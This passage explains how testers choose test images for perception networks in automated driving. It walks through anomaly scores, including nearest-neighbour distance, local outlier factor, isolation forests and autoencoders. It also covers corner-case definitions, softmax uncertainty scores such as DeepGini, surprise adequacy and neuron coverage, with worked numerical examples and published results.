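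Suppose a layer has only two units and the training set has five images. Four show ordinary streets, and the fifth is a grey frame from an earlier camera failure, included by accident. The tester scores two new images: the parked van, with activation vector (6, 7), and a new grey frame, with (10, 1). Dividing each vector by its length gives (0.65, 0.76) and (1.00, 0.10).

| Training image | Activation vector | After division by length | Distance to van | Distance to new grey frame |
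|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street A | (3, 4) | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Street B | (4, 3) | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Street C | (5, 5) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Street D | (5, 12) | (0.38, 0.92) | 0.31 | 1.03 |
| Old grey frame | (12, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.84 | 0.10 |

With k = 1, the van scores 0.07 and the grey frame 0.10, so they look about equally normal. This happens because the old grey frame is a close neighbour of the new one. With k = 3, the van scores 0.22 and the grey frame 0.67, a clear difference. A larger k protects against a few bad images in the reference data, but it also makes any group of fewer than k similar images look unusual. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a training set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes.

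A threshold that lets 95% of normal images pass flags too many images for choosing test cases. In a pool of a million mostly ordinary frames, it would flag about 50,000 ordinary ones. A tester with a fixed labelling budget can skip the threshold and take the images with the highest anomaly scores.

Researchers usually report two measures for such methods. One, called the miss rate here, is the share of unusual images that wrongly pass when the threshold lets 95% of normal images through. The other is the AUROC, the probability that a random unusual image scores as more unusual than a random normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score had an average miss rate of 29% across five collections of foreign images, compared with 38% for a rival method that assumes a bell-shaped cloud of vectors for each class. When Sun and colleagues instead trained the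 network to pull images of the same class closer together, the nearest-neighbour score's miss rate fell to 11%.

### Local density, isolation and reconstruction

A plain distance measure applies the same scale to the whole pool, although some kinds of scene vary much more than others. City frames, for example, differ from each other much more than motorway frames do, so an odd motorway frame may be closer to its neighbours than an ordinary city frame is to its own. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) show in *LOF* that no single distance threshold can solve this problem in general, and instead compare each point's density with that of its neighbours.

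Their local outlier factor starts from the reachability distance between a point p and a neighbour o. This is the ordinary distance d(p, o) or the distance from o to its own k-th neighbour, whichever is larger, which smooths out chance differences between very close points. The local density of p is one divided by the average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours:

lrd(p) = 1 / mean of reach-dist(p, o)

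LOF(p) = mean of lrd(o) / lrd(p)

A point deep inside a cluster has a factor of about 1. Suppose an odd motorway frame has an average reachability distance of 0.20, and each of its neighbours has 0.05. Its factor is 0.20/0.05 = 4. If a city frame and its neighbours all have an average of 0.25, the city frame's factor is 1, although ranking by plain distance would place it above the motorway frame.

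An isolation forest avoids distances altogether. As Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, describe it, the algorithm picks one entry of the vectors at random, picks a random value within the range of that entry, and splits the data there. It repeats this on each part until every image is alone. An unusual image tends to end up alone after only a few splits. The algorithm builds many such trees and averages the number of splits, h(x), for each image. The score is

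s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n,

where E[h(x)] is that average, n is the number of images in a tree, and H(i) is approximately ln(i) + 0.577. The term c(n) is the number of splits that an average image needs. For 256 images it is about 10.2, so an image that is alone after 4 splits scores 0.76 and one that needs 12 scores 0.44. The running time grows only in proportion to the amount of data, which suits a large pool. A weakness is that each split uses a single entry, so the method can overlook unusual points that line up with a normal cluster along one axis. For images, a variant called deep isolation forest first passes the data through several randomly initialised networks and then builds trees on the results.

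The fourth selector uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder e compresses the image x to a short list of numbers and a decoder d rebuilds the image from them. Developers train the autoencoder on ordinary images, so it should rebuild those well and strange ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − d(e(x))‖².

The expectation that autoencoders reconstruct anomalies poorly is often wrong. Ruff and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and tested whether its reconstruction error could separate damaged digits from clean ones. The AUROC was 100% for digits with random noise but only 53% for rotated ones. On photographs of zippers with manufacturing defects, it was 35%, worse than guessing, while another method reached 92%. No method was best on every test, and simple methods sometimes beat deep networks. An autoencoder may also miss a uniformly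 grey frame, because an image without detail is easy to reconstruct.

### Why not compare pixels directly

All four scores can use raw pixels, but they work poorly on photographs. Ruff and colleagues point out that a white cat can be closer in pixel values to a dog than to other cats. In a street image, the road and the sky cover most of the area, so a change in brightness alters far more pixels than a pedestrian does. A slight camera movement changes nearly every pixel value, even though the scene stays the same.

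Activation vectors reduce these problems because a trained network responds to shapes and objects. But the network also discards information that its training task did not require. If the classifier gives an image of a rolled-up carpet on the road a vector close to those of "clear road" images, the selector will skip it, and the tester will miss the kind of error they want to find.

Features from a different network can help detect anomalies. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested networks trained on large and varied image collections, using street scenes from 50 cities in the Cityscapes dataset as normal data. They compared two networks of the same design by applying the same density model to the features of each. With features learned from the ImageNet photo collection, the density model missed 53%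 of street images with an artificially inserted object. With features from Grounding DINO, which was trained to find objects from text descriptions, it missed 2%.

Keser and colleagues also checked whether unusual images are harder for a perception model. They trained a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, on Cityscapes and tested it on street images from India. The overlap between predicted and true areas was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the quarter closest to the training data. Unfamiliar images were therefore harder on average, but the network also did poorly on the most familiar ones, and a selector based on density alone would miss many of those errors.

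A single vector for the whole image can fail to capture a small object, such as a balloon or a box on the road. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) instead computes a vector for each patch of the image and averages the distances from that patch to its k nearest reference patches. A tester can then rank images by their most unusual patch.

### An early method: predicting the next frame

Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, used time instead of a collection of reference images. They call a situation a corner case if a relevant object in a relevant location behaves in a way the system can't predict. This is a much broader use of the term than EASA's. The object has to be relevant because some unpredictable things, such as an aircraft entering the image high in the sky, hardly ever matter for driving.

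The method has three parts. One network predicts the current video frame from the frames before it, and the squared difference between the predicted and actual value, e², measures the surprise at each pixel. Another network assigns each pixel to one of 19 classes, and the method sets the error to zero unless the class is one of eight that can move, such as person, car or bicycle. The third part gives more weight to pixels near the bottom of the picture, on the rough assumption that these are closer to the car:

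score = Σ e² · (1 − h/(H − 1))

Here h is the pixel's row, counted from the bottom, and H is the number of rows. A pixel in the bottom row has full weight, one halfway up has half weight, and one at the top has no weight. Finally, the method rescales the scores to the range 0 to 1.

Bolte and colleagues tried this on three demonstration videos from Cityscapes, training the prediction network on two and testing it on the third. Fine textures produced large errors even in ordinary scenes, so they blurred both pictures before comparing them. In the video they present, a woman suddenly crossing the street in a bend scored highest. An oncoming car and a car turning off while the test car overtook it also scored fairly high. These are sensible choices, but no labelled corner cases existed at the time, so they could not report how many the method missed or how often it raised false alarms.

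The filter is also risky because it depends on a perception network of the kind under test. If that network mistakes a fallen cyclist for part of the road, the filter deletes the error. The filter also excludes lost cargo by design, because cargo is not on the list of moving classes. If the tester rescales scores within a single recording, the most surprising frame gets a score of 1 even in an uneventful drive, so scores from different recordings are not comparable.

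### Corner cases as gaps in the training data

In October 2025, Schmidt and colleagues proposed defining corner cases entirely by the training data. An image x with correct label y is a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of images and labels the network was trained on. A corner case for one network may therefore be routine for another. For example, foggy images stop being corner cases once developers add them to the training set.

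The definition covers two kinds of corner case. A semantic corner case is a picture that looks familiar as a whole but has something new in part of it, such as an aeroplane on the road when the training data contain none. A covariate corner case shows familiar objects, but the whole picture looks different, for example because of fog or a failing sensor.

Their detection framework treats these separately. For new objects, it uses one of two existing networks, U3HS or Prior2Former, which assign a class and an uncertainty to every pixel. The network gives each pixel an amount of evidence κ for each of K classes, and the uncertainty is K/Σκ. With ten classes, total evidence of 100 gives an uncertainty of 0.1, and 12.5 gives 0.8. The framework then groups uncertain pixels into objects. Schmidt and colleagues show that both networks pick out two new objects, a frisbee and a bear, but cite earlier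 papers for measured results on new objects.

For changes to the whole picture, the framework averages the network's features over all positions, which leaves one vector per image. It scores this vector by its distance to the 50th nearest training image or by a density model made of several bell-shaped clouds. As a baseline, Schmidt and colleagues also averaged the uncertainty over all pixels. They used Cityscapes as the normal data and compared it with five other sets:

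| Compared with Cityscapes | Miss rate, 50th neighbour | AUROC, 50th neighbour | AUROC, average uncertainty of U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets in India (IDD) | 0.85% | 99.76% | 9.51% |
| Another driving data set (A2D2) | 0.85% | 99.85% | 37.02% |
| Real fog, rain, snow and night (ACDC) | 0.20% | 99.90% | 29.52% |
| Cityscapes with rain added | 5.38% | 98.92% | 44.58% |
| Cityscapes with fog added | 62.01% | 85.12% | 50.22% |

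The density model gave nearly the same results as the neighbour distance. The average uncertainty was useless. For the Indian streets, its AUROC was 9.51%, which means that U3HS usually assigned lower average uncertainty to foreign images than to familiar ones. A tester who wants to find changes to the whole scene should therefore not simply average pixel uncertainties.

The near-perfect figures probably overstate the method's performance. The three easiest sets come from other cameras, while the two hardest consist of Cityscapes pictures with weather added, so the score may partly reflect the change of camera. Schmidt and colleagues describe A2D2 as including only a minor shift, yet the method separates it almost perfectly. Keser and colleagues ran a stricter test by adding the clear-weather ACDC images to the normal data, so that the camera no longer distinguished the bad-weather images.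 Their Grounding DINO method then missed about 35% of the images with real rain, although it had caught all the images with artificial drops on the lens.

Schmidt and colleagues argue that light fog is barely a corner case, because it hardly differs from the training data and does little harm. They repeated the test at three fog densities and measured how well Prior2Former labelled the pixels of the same images. In the lightest fog, the detector missed 84% of images and Prior2Former scored 75.8%. In medium fog the figures were 45% and 73.6%, and in the thickest 7% and 68.5%. The explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the images the detector misses matter less to a tester. But it rests on three densities of one artificial effect, and someone could excuse almost any detector by saying that the images it missed were never proper corner cases.

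The experiments also included simulated sensor faults: random noise at 50 strengths and white boxes of 20 sizes. The method detected stronger noise and larger boxes more reliably. The boxes covered 0.7% to 11.9% of the image, because the method could not reliably detect smaller ones. In an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, 0.7% is a square with sides of about 121 pixels. A distant pedestrian is smaller than that, so one averaged vector per image is a poor way to find unusual pedestrians.

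Schmidt and colleagues studied combined cases by adding fog to Lost and Found, a data set of unexpected obstacles on the road. They measured average precision, which is high if the obstacle's pixels have higher uncertainty than the rest.

| Fog density | Precision on obstacles, U3HS | Precision on obstacles, Prior2Former | Share of foggy images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 66.6% | – |
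| 0.005 | 51.7% | 67.6% | 92.3% |
| 0.01 | 49.6% | 68.2% | 84.6% |
| 0.02 | 50.1% | 69.6% | 47.8% |

Fog made obstacles harder to find for U3HS, but Prior2Former did slightly better in fog than without it. Two rare conditions together are therefore not always harder than one, and the tester has to measure the effect for each network. The fog was harder to detect here than in Cityscapes, where the method missed only 7% of the images with the densest fog.

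### The dispute over lists of examples

The definition by density is a response to earlier work that sorts corner cases into levels, from faulty pixels to whole traffic scenarios, with examples for each. Schmidt and colleagues object that these examples reflect what people find difficult, while a network's difficulties depend on its data. They cite a list that counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the automated driving systems that BMW and Daimler sell for limited use work only in traffic jams. They also object that the lists mix up perception with behaviour. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car may be easy to recognise, and the danger is that little time is left to brake.

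Defenders of the lists can answer that they were never meant to replace data. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) links each level to suitable detection methods, so a developer can look up how to detect a given problem. A list is also easier to check. A regulator can ask whether the test included people in wheelchairs, but cannot easily verify that it included images with P(x, y) ≈ 0, especially as nobody has set a threshold for "close to zero". A list can also reveal gaps in the pool, as the search for wheelchairs in nuScenes did.

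The defender can also cite the experiments. Schmidt and colleagues had to choose fog, rain, night, foreign streets and broken pixels to test their detector, which amounts to a list of examples. They also concede that their definition doesn't cover dangers that a single image can't show, such as a child hidden behind a parked car. However, no list of reasonable length would have included the inflatable costume. The objection holds against using a list as the only selector, but a tester still needs a list to check a density score and to notice what the pool lacks.

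### What these selectors do with the six images

The grey frame should rank near the top, at least with a nearest-neighbour score on good features. The balloon should too, if the tester scores patches or the balloon fills enough of the picture. These rankings don't measure danger, so the balloon may rank above the pedestrian in the snow.

That pedestrian will also rank highly if the reference data contain few snowy nights. But the score comes mostly from the darkness and the snow, which cover the whole picture, so an empty road on the same night will rank about as high. A tester who wants people in the snow has to filter the results by object. These methods have the biggest advantage over a grid of conditions in the case of the costume, because an unusual patch stands out even if nobody has described it. The costume will stand out less if the features come from the classifier itself and the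 network has learned to treat all upright figures alike.

The parked van gets a low score because it lies in one of the densest parts of the pool, among thousands of other parked vans in daylight. Using the classifier's own features may not help, because the van's vector may then lie among those of "clear road" images, which are just as common. The mislabelled cyclist also gets a low score, because the selectors ignore labels and the picture is ordinary.

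### Sorting the results

Recording errors often get the highest scores in a real pool, so a person has to sort the high-scoring images before the test. The first step is to remove near-duplicates. A camera that fails for ten minutes at ten frames per second leaves 6,000 grey frames. If the tester compares the pool with the training data, these frames can use up a labelling budget of 5,000 images. If the tester compares the pool with itself, with k = 50, every grey frame has thousands of near-identical neighbours, so its distance falls to almost zero and the failure disappears from the results. Keeping one frame from each run of near-identical frames solves both problems.

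The tester then removes the remaining grey frames from the classification test. They have no correct class, so any score on them is arbitrary. If 100 of 1,000 selected cases are grey and the tester counts each as a misprediction, accuracy drops by up to ten percentage points even though the classifier is no worse at recognising objects. The tester can discard these frames if another part of the car already detects camera failures and has its own tests. Otherwise they belong in a separate fault test, which the system passes if it reports the failure or stops relying on the camera. Schmidt and colleagues' graded noise and white boxes are a useful model for this test because they show how severe the damage must be before the system detects it.

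If a person can still name the object in an image despite dead pixels or a dirty lens, the image has a correct label and can stay in the classification test. A completely white frame may come from a broken sensor or from a working camera pointed at a low sun, which the car will regularly encounter and has to handle. Testers can usually identify the cause from the camera's error log and the frames just before and after.

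## Inputs that surprise the network or leave it uncertain

The selectors described so far do not use the class that the network assigns to an image. They can identify rare images, which may be easy for the network to classify, but can miss common images that are hard. To find hard images, testers can run the classifier on the whole candidate pool and rank the images using either the softmax values from the output layer or the activation vectors from the hidden layers. The softmax values may favour one class or be spread over several. Testers can compare an image's activation vector with those of training images that the network put in the same class. Neither ranking needs labels for the pool, and running a trained network on an image costs far less than paying someone to label it.

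### How evenly the network spreads its softmax values

Suppose a network with three classes returns (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for one image and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for another. The second image is a better candidate for a test because the network hardly prefers its first choice to the others. The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the highest softmax value, which gives 0.02 and 0.5. Another is the entropy of the softmax values, often called predictive entropy:

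H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed a third score, which needs no logarithms:

DeepGini = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

This is 1 − (0.9604 + 0.0001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.04 for the first image and 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62 for the second.

DeepGini is the chance that two random draws of a class differ, using the softmax values as probabilities. The chance of drawing class i both times is pᵢ², so the sum of these squares is the chance that the draws agree, and DeepGini is one minus that sum. It is highest when all N classes have the same value, 1/N, and then equals 1 − 1/N, or 0.9 for a classifier with ten classes.

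| Softmax values | One minus the highest | DeepGini | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.03 |

All three scores rank images in the same order when there are only two classes, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose the road-object classifier gives one image 0.55 for "pedestrian" and 0.05 for each of the other nine classes, and gives another image 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "cyclist". DeepGini ranks the first image higher, at 0.675 against 0.5, while the simplest score ranks the second higher, at 0.5 against 0.45.

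### Simple scores do as well as DeepGini

Feng and colleagues measured how early a ranking places the images that the network gets wrong. Suppose a test set has n images, k of them are mispredictions, and oᵢ is the position of the i-th misprediction in the ranking. The measure is

APFD = 1 − Σ oᵢ/(kn) + 1/(2n).

APFD stands for "average percentage of fault detection", although it counts mispredictions rather than their underlying causes. A ranking of ten images with its two mispredictions in first and third place scores 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. The best order would score 0.90 and the worst 0.10. Feng and colleagues rescale this range to 0–1, so the example becomes 0.94 and a random order averages 0.5.

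DeepGini was tested on four datasets of small images, with two networks for each. For one network on the MNIST digits, it scored 0.984 and took less than half a second to rank 10,000 images. The rival rankings, based on counts of active units, scored at most 0.66, and one took more than nine hours.

Weiss and Tonella (2022) confirmed in a larger study, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, that DeepGini beats those rivals. They trained 32,200 networks for four tasks, partly because random differences in training can change how well a selector works. Entropy and the highest softmax value did as well as DeepGini, so the advantage comes from using the softmax values rather than from DeepGini's formula, and a tester can choose whichever score is easiest to explain. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026)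 extends such comparisons to distribution shifts.

### Mistakes the network makes with confidence

The main objection to all these scores is that they depend on the network to indicate its own mistakes. The parked van in the example pool has a softmax value of 0.99 for "clear road". If the other nine classes share the remaining 0.01, its DeepGini score is about 0.02, which puts it near the bottom of the ranking with hundreds of thousands of correctly classified inputs. A tester working down from the top will run out of money long before reaching it.

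Even a network with accurate confidence values makes such mistakes. Suppose it assigns a confidence of 0.99 to 950,000 of a million images and is wrong on 1% of them. It assigns 0.6 to the other 50,000 and is wrong on 40%.

| Group | Images | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (0.99) | 950,000 | 940,500 | 9,500 |
| Uncertain (0.6) | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |

Labelling 5,000 images from the uncertain group would reveal about 2,000 mispredictions, while labelling 5,000 random images would reveal about 150. This is a strong argument for using the score. But about a third of all mispredictions are in the confident group, and labelling every uncertain image would reveal none of them. If the network is overconfident and actually gets 2% of the confident group wrong, that group contains 19,000 mispredictions, nearly as many as the uncertain group.

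The example also shows the opposite problem. The network classifies 60% of the uncertain images correctly, so the tester has to check three correct answers for every two mistakes. Some of the correctly classified images are ambiguous to people too, such as one of a person pushing a bicycle. They are still worth checking, because a small change in the scene might change the network's answer.

Uncertainty scores are probably least reliable in rare conditions. *DeepGD* (2023) warns that they become unreliable if the network has had too little training. A network can be well trained overall but have seen hardly any snowy nights, so its softmax values for those images are less reliable than those for dry streets. This is consistent with Houben and colleagues' finding that classifiers often give high confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

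Confident mistakes may also matter more for safety than uncertain ones. Weiss and Tonella note that a wrong prediction doesn't always cause the whole system to fail, because other parts may compensate. If a classifier gives similar scores to "pedestrian" and "clear road", the car can slow down or give more weight to its radar. A score of 0.99 for "clear road" wouldn't trigger either response. Uncertainty scores are a good first selector because they take little compute and find many mistakes, but a safety test can't rely on them alone because they miss the confident ones.

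### Surprise as low density

Surprise adequacy might catch some confident mistakes because it uses the network's hidden layers. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) defines it as how much an input's activation vector differs from those of the training data. The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues also compares activation vectors, but Kim and colleagues add the predicted class. They compare a new image classified as "clear road" only with training images that the network also classifies as "clear road". An image may look normal among all the training data but be very unusual for its predicted class.

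The first version of the score uses kernel density estimation, a way of estimating how common each value is from a limited sample. The method places a small bell-shaped curve K on each training vector and averages the curves. If α(x) is the activation vector of image x, and the training set has n images of the predicted class, the estimated density is

f(x) = (1/n) Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ)).

The density is high where many training vectors lie close together. The score should rise as the density falls, so Kim and colleagues take the negative logarithm:

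LSA(x) = −ln f(x).

LSA stands for likelihood-based surprise adequacy. Suppose, for simplicity, that the layer has one unit, three training images of the class gave it the values 2, 3 and 4, and each bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. A new image with the value 3 has an estimated density of 0.294 and a score of 1.22, while one with the value 7 has a density of 0.0015 and a score of 6.49.

Very narrow bell curves make every new image look surprising, and very wide ones hide the differences. The calculation also becomes unstable with many units, so Kim and colleagues use one layer at a time and drop units that hardly vary across the training data.

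A variant that needs less computation fits a single Gaussian distribution to the training vectors and measures how far a new image's vector is from the centre, allowing for the distribution's shape. Weiss and Tonella explain that the time it needs for a new image doesn't grow with the size of the training set. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, the Hyundai case study, uses this variant.

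### Surprise as a ratio of distances

The second version needs no density estimate. It has three steps:

1. Find the training image xₐ that is closest to the new image x among those with the same predicted class, and measure the distance a between their activation vectors.
2. Starting from xₐ, find the closest training image x_b of any other class, and measure the distance b between xₐ and x_b.
3. Divide the first distance by the second: DSA(x) = a/b.

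Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) divides the first distance by the second because a distance of 2 is large if the nearest other class is 3 away but small if it is 30 away.

Suppose a layer has two units. Three training images of pedestrians have the vectors (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3), and three of cyclists have (5, 3), (6, 5) and (7, 4). The network classifies three new images as "pedestrian":

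| New image | Activation vector | Distance a | Distance b | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1.5) | 0.5 | 4.12 | 0.12 |
| B | (2, 5) | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| C | (4, 3) | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

Image A is an ordinary pedestrian. B and C are more surprising, and their scores are equal because both are 2 away from the same known pedestrian, (2, 3). But C lies between the two classes, only 1 away from a cyclist, while B is far from all the cyclists. The network is probably more likely to misclassify C. The score doesn't reflect this because b is measured from the known pedestrian, not from the new image.

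### What the first experiments found

Kim and colleagues first sorted the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 by how surprising they were to the network. Accuracy was lowest among the most surprising images and rose as the researchers added less surprising ones. This is the most relevant result for test selection because the images were unaltered and the scores were related to actual mistakes.

Most of the other experiments used adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a network fail. The researchers created them in five ways and checked whether the distance-based score could separate them from ordinary test images. When the score used all the network's units, its AUROC was 97% to 99% on MNIST and 72% to 93% on CIFAR-10.

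The choice of layer made a large difference. For one kind of adversarial example on MNIST, the density-based score reached an AUROC of more than 99% in every earlier layer but only 38% in the last hidden layer, where the altered images looked more normal than the genuine ones. A tester who checks only the last hidden layer can therefore miss an image that looks odd earlier in the network. On CIFAR-10, however, the distance-based score often worked best in the deepest layers, so no single layer is best in every case.

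Kim and colleagues recommended test sets that range from familiar to very surprising inputs, rather than only the most surprising ones. A picture of a traffic sign would surprise a classifier of animal photos, but it wouldn't help test how well the classifier recognises animals. They measured a test set's variety with surprise coverage, which divides the range of surprise scores into equal intervals and counts how many contain at least one image. They also retrained networks on images drawn from narrower or wider ranges of surprise. The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 combinations of network, score and type of altered image, so the evidence favoured variety, but not overwhelmingly.

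In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) repeated part of this work with 100 networks of the same design, each trained separately. They tested adversarial examples and more realistic changes, such as altered contrast.

| Score | Mean AUROC, adversarial images | Mean AUROC, realistic changes |
|---|---|---|
| Density-based (LSA) | 92.4% | 77.9% |
| Distance-based (DSA) | 97.1% | 83.5% |

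The lower figures for realistic changes matter more for a pool of road images, which should include some taken in bad light or through dirty lenses but hardly any adversarial examples. The test also measured only whether the score could be used to detect altered images, regardless of whether the network classified them correctly.

Random differences in training moved the density-based score's AUROC on adversarial images between 88.2% and 96.3% across the 100 networks. Weiss and colleagues recommend averaging the score over several independently trained networks. This works for a study of the method, but a tester has to judge the one network that will go into the car, and an image with a high surprise score on the other networks may not have one on that network.

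Computing time is another drawback. The distance-based score compares each new image with the whole training set, so a pool of a million images and a training set of 100,000 would need up to 100 billion comparisons. Weiss and colleagues improved the code and cut the time for 10,000 MNIST images on one desktop computer from over two minutes to four seconds. They also saved time by using a random third of the training data, which lowered the AUROC on adversarial images by less than one percentage point. With road images, however, this would also drop about two thirds of the few snowy nights in the training data, which may make new images of snowy nights look more surprising than they should.

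### Adapting the score to corner cases

In *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021) changed the distance-based score to find corner cases, which they define as inputs that the network gets wrong or would get wrong after a small change. Unlike EASA's definition, this one depends on how reliably the network handles an image, not on how rare the image is.

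They propose three changes:

- The first measures b from the new image itself to the nearest training image of another class. In the example above, C's score rises to 2/1 = 2 and B's falls to 2/3.61 = 0.55, so the image between the classes now ranks first.
- The second replaces the nearest training images with the centres of their classes. One odd training image can then no longer make a similar new image look normal, as the old grey frame did in the nearest-neighbour example.
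- The third uses the centre of a small group of training images around each nearest neighbour. This also reduces the influence of a single odd image, but preserves more of the local detail that a class centre averages away. The experiments used groups of 20.

Ouyang and colleagues tested all four versions on MNIST and on factory photographs of metal castings, which a network sorted into good and defective parts. They measured how well each score separated mispredictions from correct answers:

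| Version | AUROC on MNIST, last layer | AUROC on castings, first layer | AUROC on castings, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.59% | 75.65% | 79.90% |
| First change | 98.33% | 75.20% | 80.02% |
| Second change | 98.75% | 75.84% | 99.52% |
| Third change | 99.66% | 94.37% | 99.08% |

The third change was the most reliable. The first hardly helped with the castings and was slightly worse than the original in the early layers, so measuring b from the new image is not enough. The large gain came from replacing single neighbours with the centres of groups.

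Even with an AUROC of 99.66%, a tester looking for mispredictions still has to sort through some correct answers. The network got 83 of the 10,000 MNIST test images wrong, and on average about 34 correct answers ranked above each misprediction. In a pool of a million images with the same error rate, that number would be about 3,400. The original score was much less useful on the castings, where an average of about 140 of the 700 correct answers ranked above each misprediction.

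The casting results also rest on only 15 mispredictions, as the network classified 97.90% of the 715 test images correctly. A few different images could change the figures considerably.

The journal version, *Improved Surprise Adequacy Tools for Corner Case Data Description and Detection* (2021), adds CIFAR-10. The highest-scoring images there tended to be dark, and many were mispredictions. The third change again found mistakes earliest. The researchers leave uncertainty scores to later work, so their results don't show that a tester would gain anything over softmax values, which take much less computation. They also compare the versions on all mispredictions together. For safety testing, it would be more useful to measure how many of the confident mistakes each version finds.

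### Counting active units

Surprise adequacy was partly a response to neuron coverage, which the testing tool DeepXplore introduced in 2017. Neuron coverage adapts structural coverage from conventional software by treating a network's units, also called neurons, like lines of code. It is the share of units whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5, for at least one test input. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes dozens of later variants.

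Several variants use the range of values that each unit produced on the training data. Boundary coverage counts how often test inputs push a unit outside this range:

boundary coverage = (units pushed above their range + units pushed below it) / (2 × number of units).

If a unit's output ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 in training and a test image raises it to 3.4, the image covers the unit's upper boundary. Each unit has two boundaries, so a network with 258 units has 516 to cover. A stricter version widens each range by a multiple of the unit's standard deviation, and a different version counts only the upper boundaries. The safety monitor that Cheng and colleagues examine uses the same ranges.

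A third variant, k-multisection coverage, divides each unit's range into k equal sections and counts how many the test inputs reach.

Testers can use any of these measures to select images, either by taking those with the highest individual coverage or by repeatedly adding the image that covers the most units or sections not yet covered. Coverage also guides fuzzers, which alter existing inputs to create new ones.

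### Why coverage is a poor guide to mistakes

The simplest criticism is that a few inputs can reach as much coverage as a whole test set. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can give 100% coverage, and Feng and colleagues found such a case when a single MNIST image activated every unit at a threshold of 0. At a threshold of 0.75, 22 images reached 84% coverage, and the other 9,978 test images added nothing.

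Boundary coverage is hard to satisfy. The whole MNIST test set covered only 8% of the boundaries, and 38 images were enough to reach that 8%. Once a tester has chosen those 38, none of the remaining images covers a new boundary, so the measure can't help choose the rest of a 5,000-image set.

The measures also discard information. Kim and colleagues point out that an activation just outside the training range counts the same as one far outside it. In k-multisection coverage, an ordinary image reaches one section of every unit. An unfamiliar image that pushes some units out of range reaches fewer sections, so its coverage is lower. A tester who prefers high coverage would rank such images last.

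The more serious criticism is that coverage has little to do with mistakes. When Feng and colleagues ordered MNIST images by neuron or boundary coverage, the rescaled APFD was between 0.38 and 0.64, against an average of 0.5 for a random order. A measure based on the most active units in each layer scored 0.023. This is so far below chance that it probably reflects how the experiment handled ties, since coverage stopped rising after at most 86 images, leaving the rest tied.

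Guo and colleagues surveyed 19 empirical studies of coverage, many of which reach similar conclusions. In 2019, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the error rate on natural inputs. They attributed earlier successes to the adversarial examples in the tests, which both raise coverage and cause mistakes, rather than to coverage itself. Yan and colleagues later compared test sets of equal size, because larger sets usually have higher coverage whatever they contain. Surprise coverage rose with the share of adversarial examples, but measures based on individual units did not reliably do so.

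Defenders of coverage can argue that ranking single images by it is an unfair test, because it was designed to judge whether a whole test set is varied enough. Guo and colleagues provide some evidence for this, reporting that neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rise as a test set includes more classes, especially when it starts with only a few. But a tester can count the predicted classes directly, without looking at any hidden units. The defense would be stronger if coverage revealed a lack of variety within a class, such as a set of pedestrian images with none in the snow.

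A better defence is that researchers have improved the measures. Some newer ones follow paths through the units that contribute most to a decision. Another, NeuraL Coverage, avoids thresholds by measuring how much the units in a layer vary and how they vary together. These measures address the complaint about lost information. It is less clear whether they also find mistakes in road images, because 64 of the 89 papers in the survey use MNIST and only 9 use the Udacity driving data.

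Guo and colleagues support further research on coverage, but they conclude that current measures often correlate only weakly with mistakes and are less effective than uncertainty or surprise for choosing test inputs. They suggest combining coverage with other information, such as the distribution of classes. For now, a tester with a limited labelling budget has little reason to choose images by neuron coverage.

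### Small changes that disturb the hidden layers

Hidden units may still be useful if testers measure how much their values change when an image is slightly altered. In *Neuron Sensitivity-Guided Test Case Selection*, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2024) make an altered copy of each image, for example by rotating or blurring it, and run both versions through the network. A unit's sensitivity is the absolute difference between its values for the two versions. To save time, they first use part of the pool to find the most sensitive units. They then add up each image's differences across those units and select the images with the highest totals.

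The researchers first tried the simpler approach of applying the DeepGini formula to hidden units. On MNIST, the network mispredicted 18.6% of the images with the top 5% of scores, compared with 21.3% of randomly chosen ones. The formula fails here because hidden units' values aren't class probabilities, so an even spread doesn't mean the network is uncertain.

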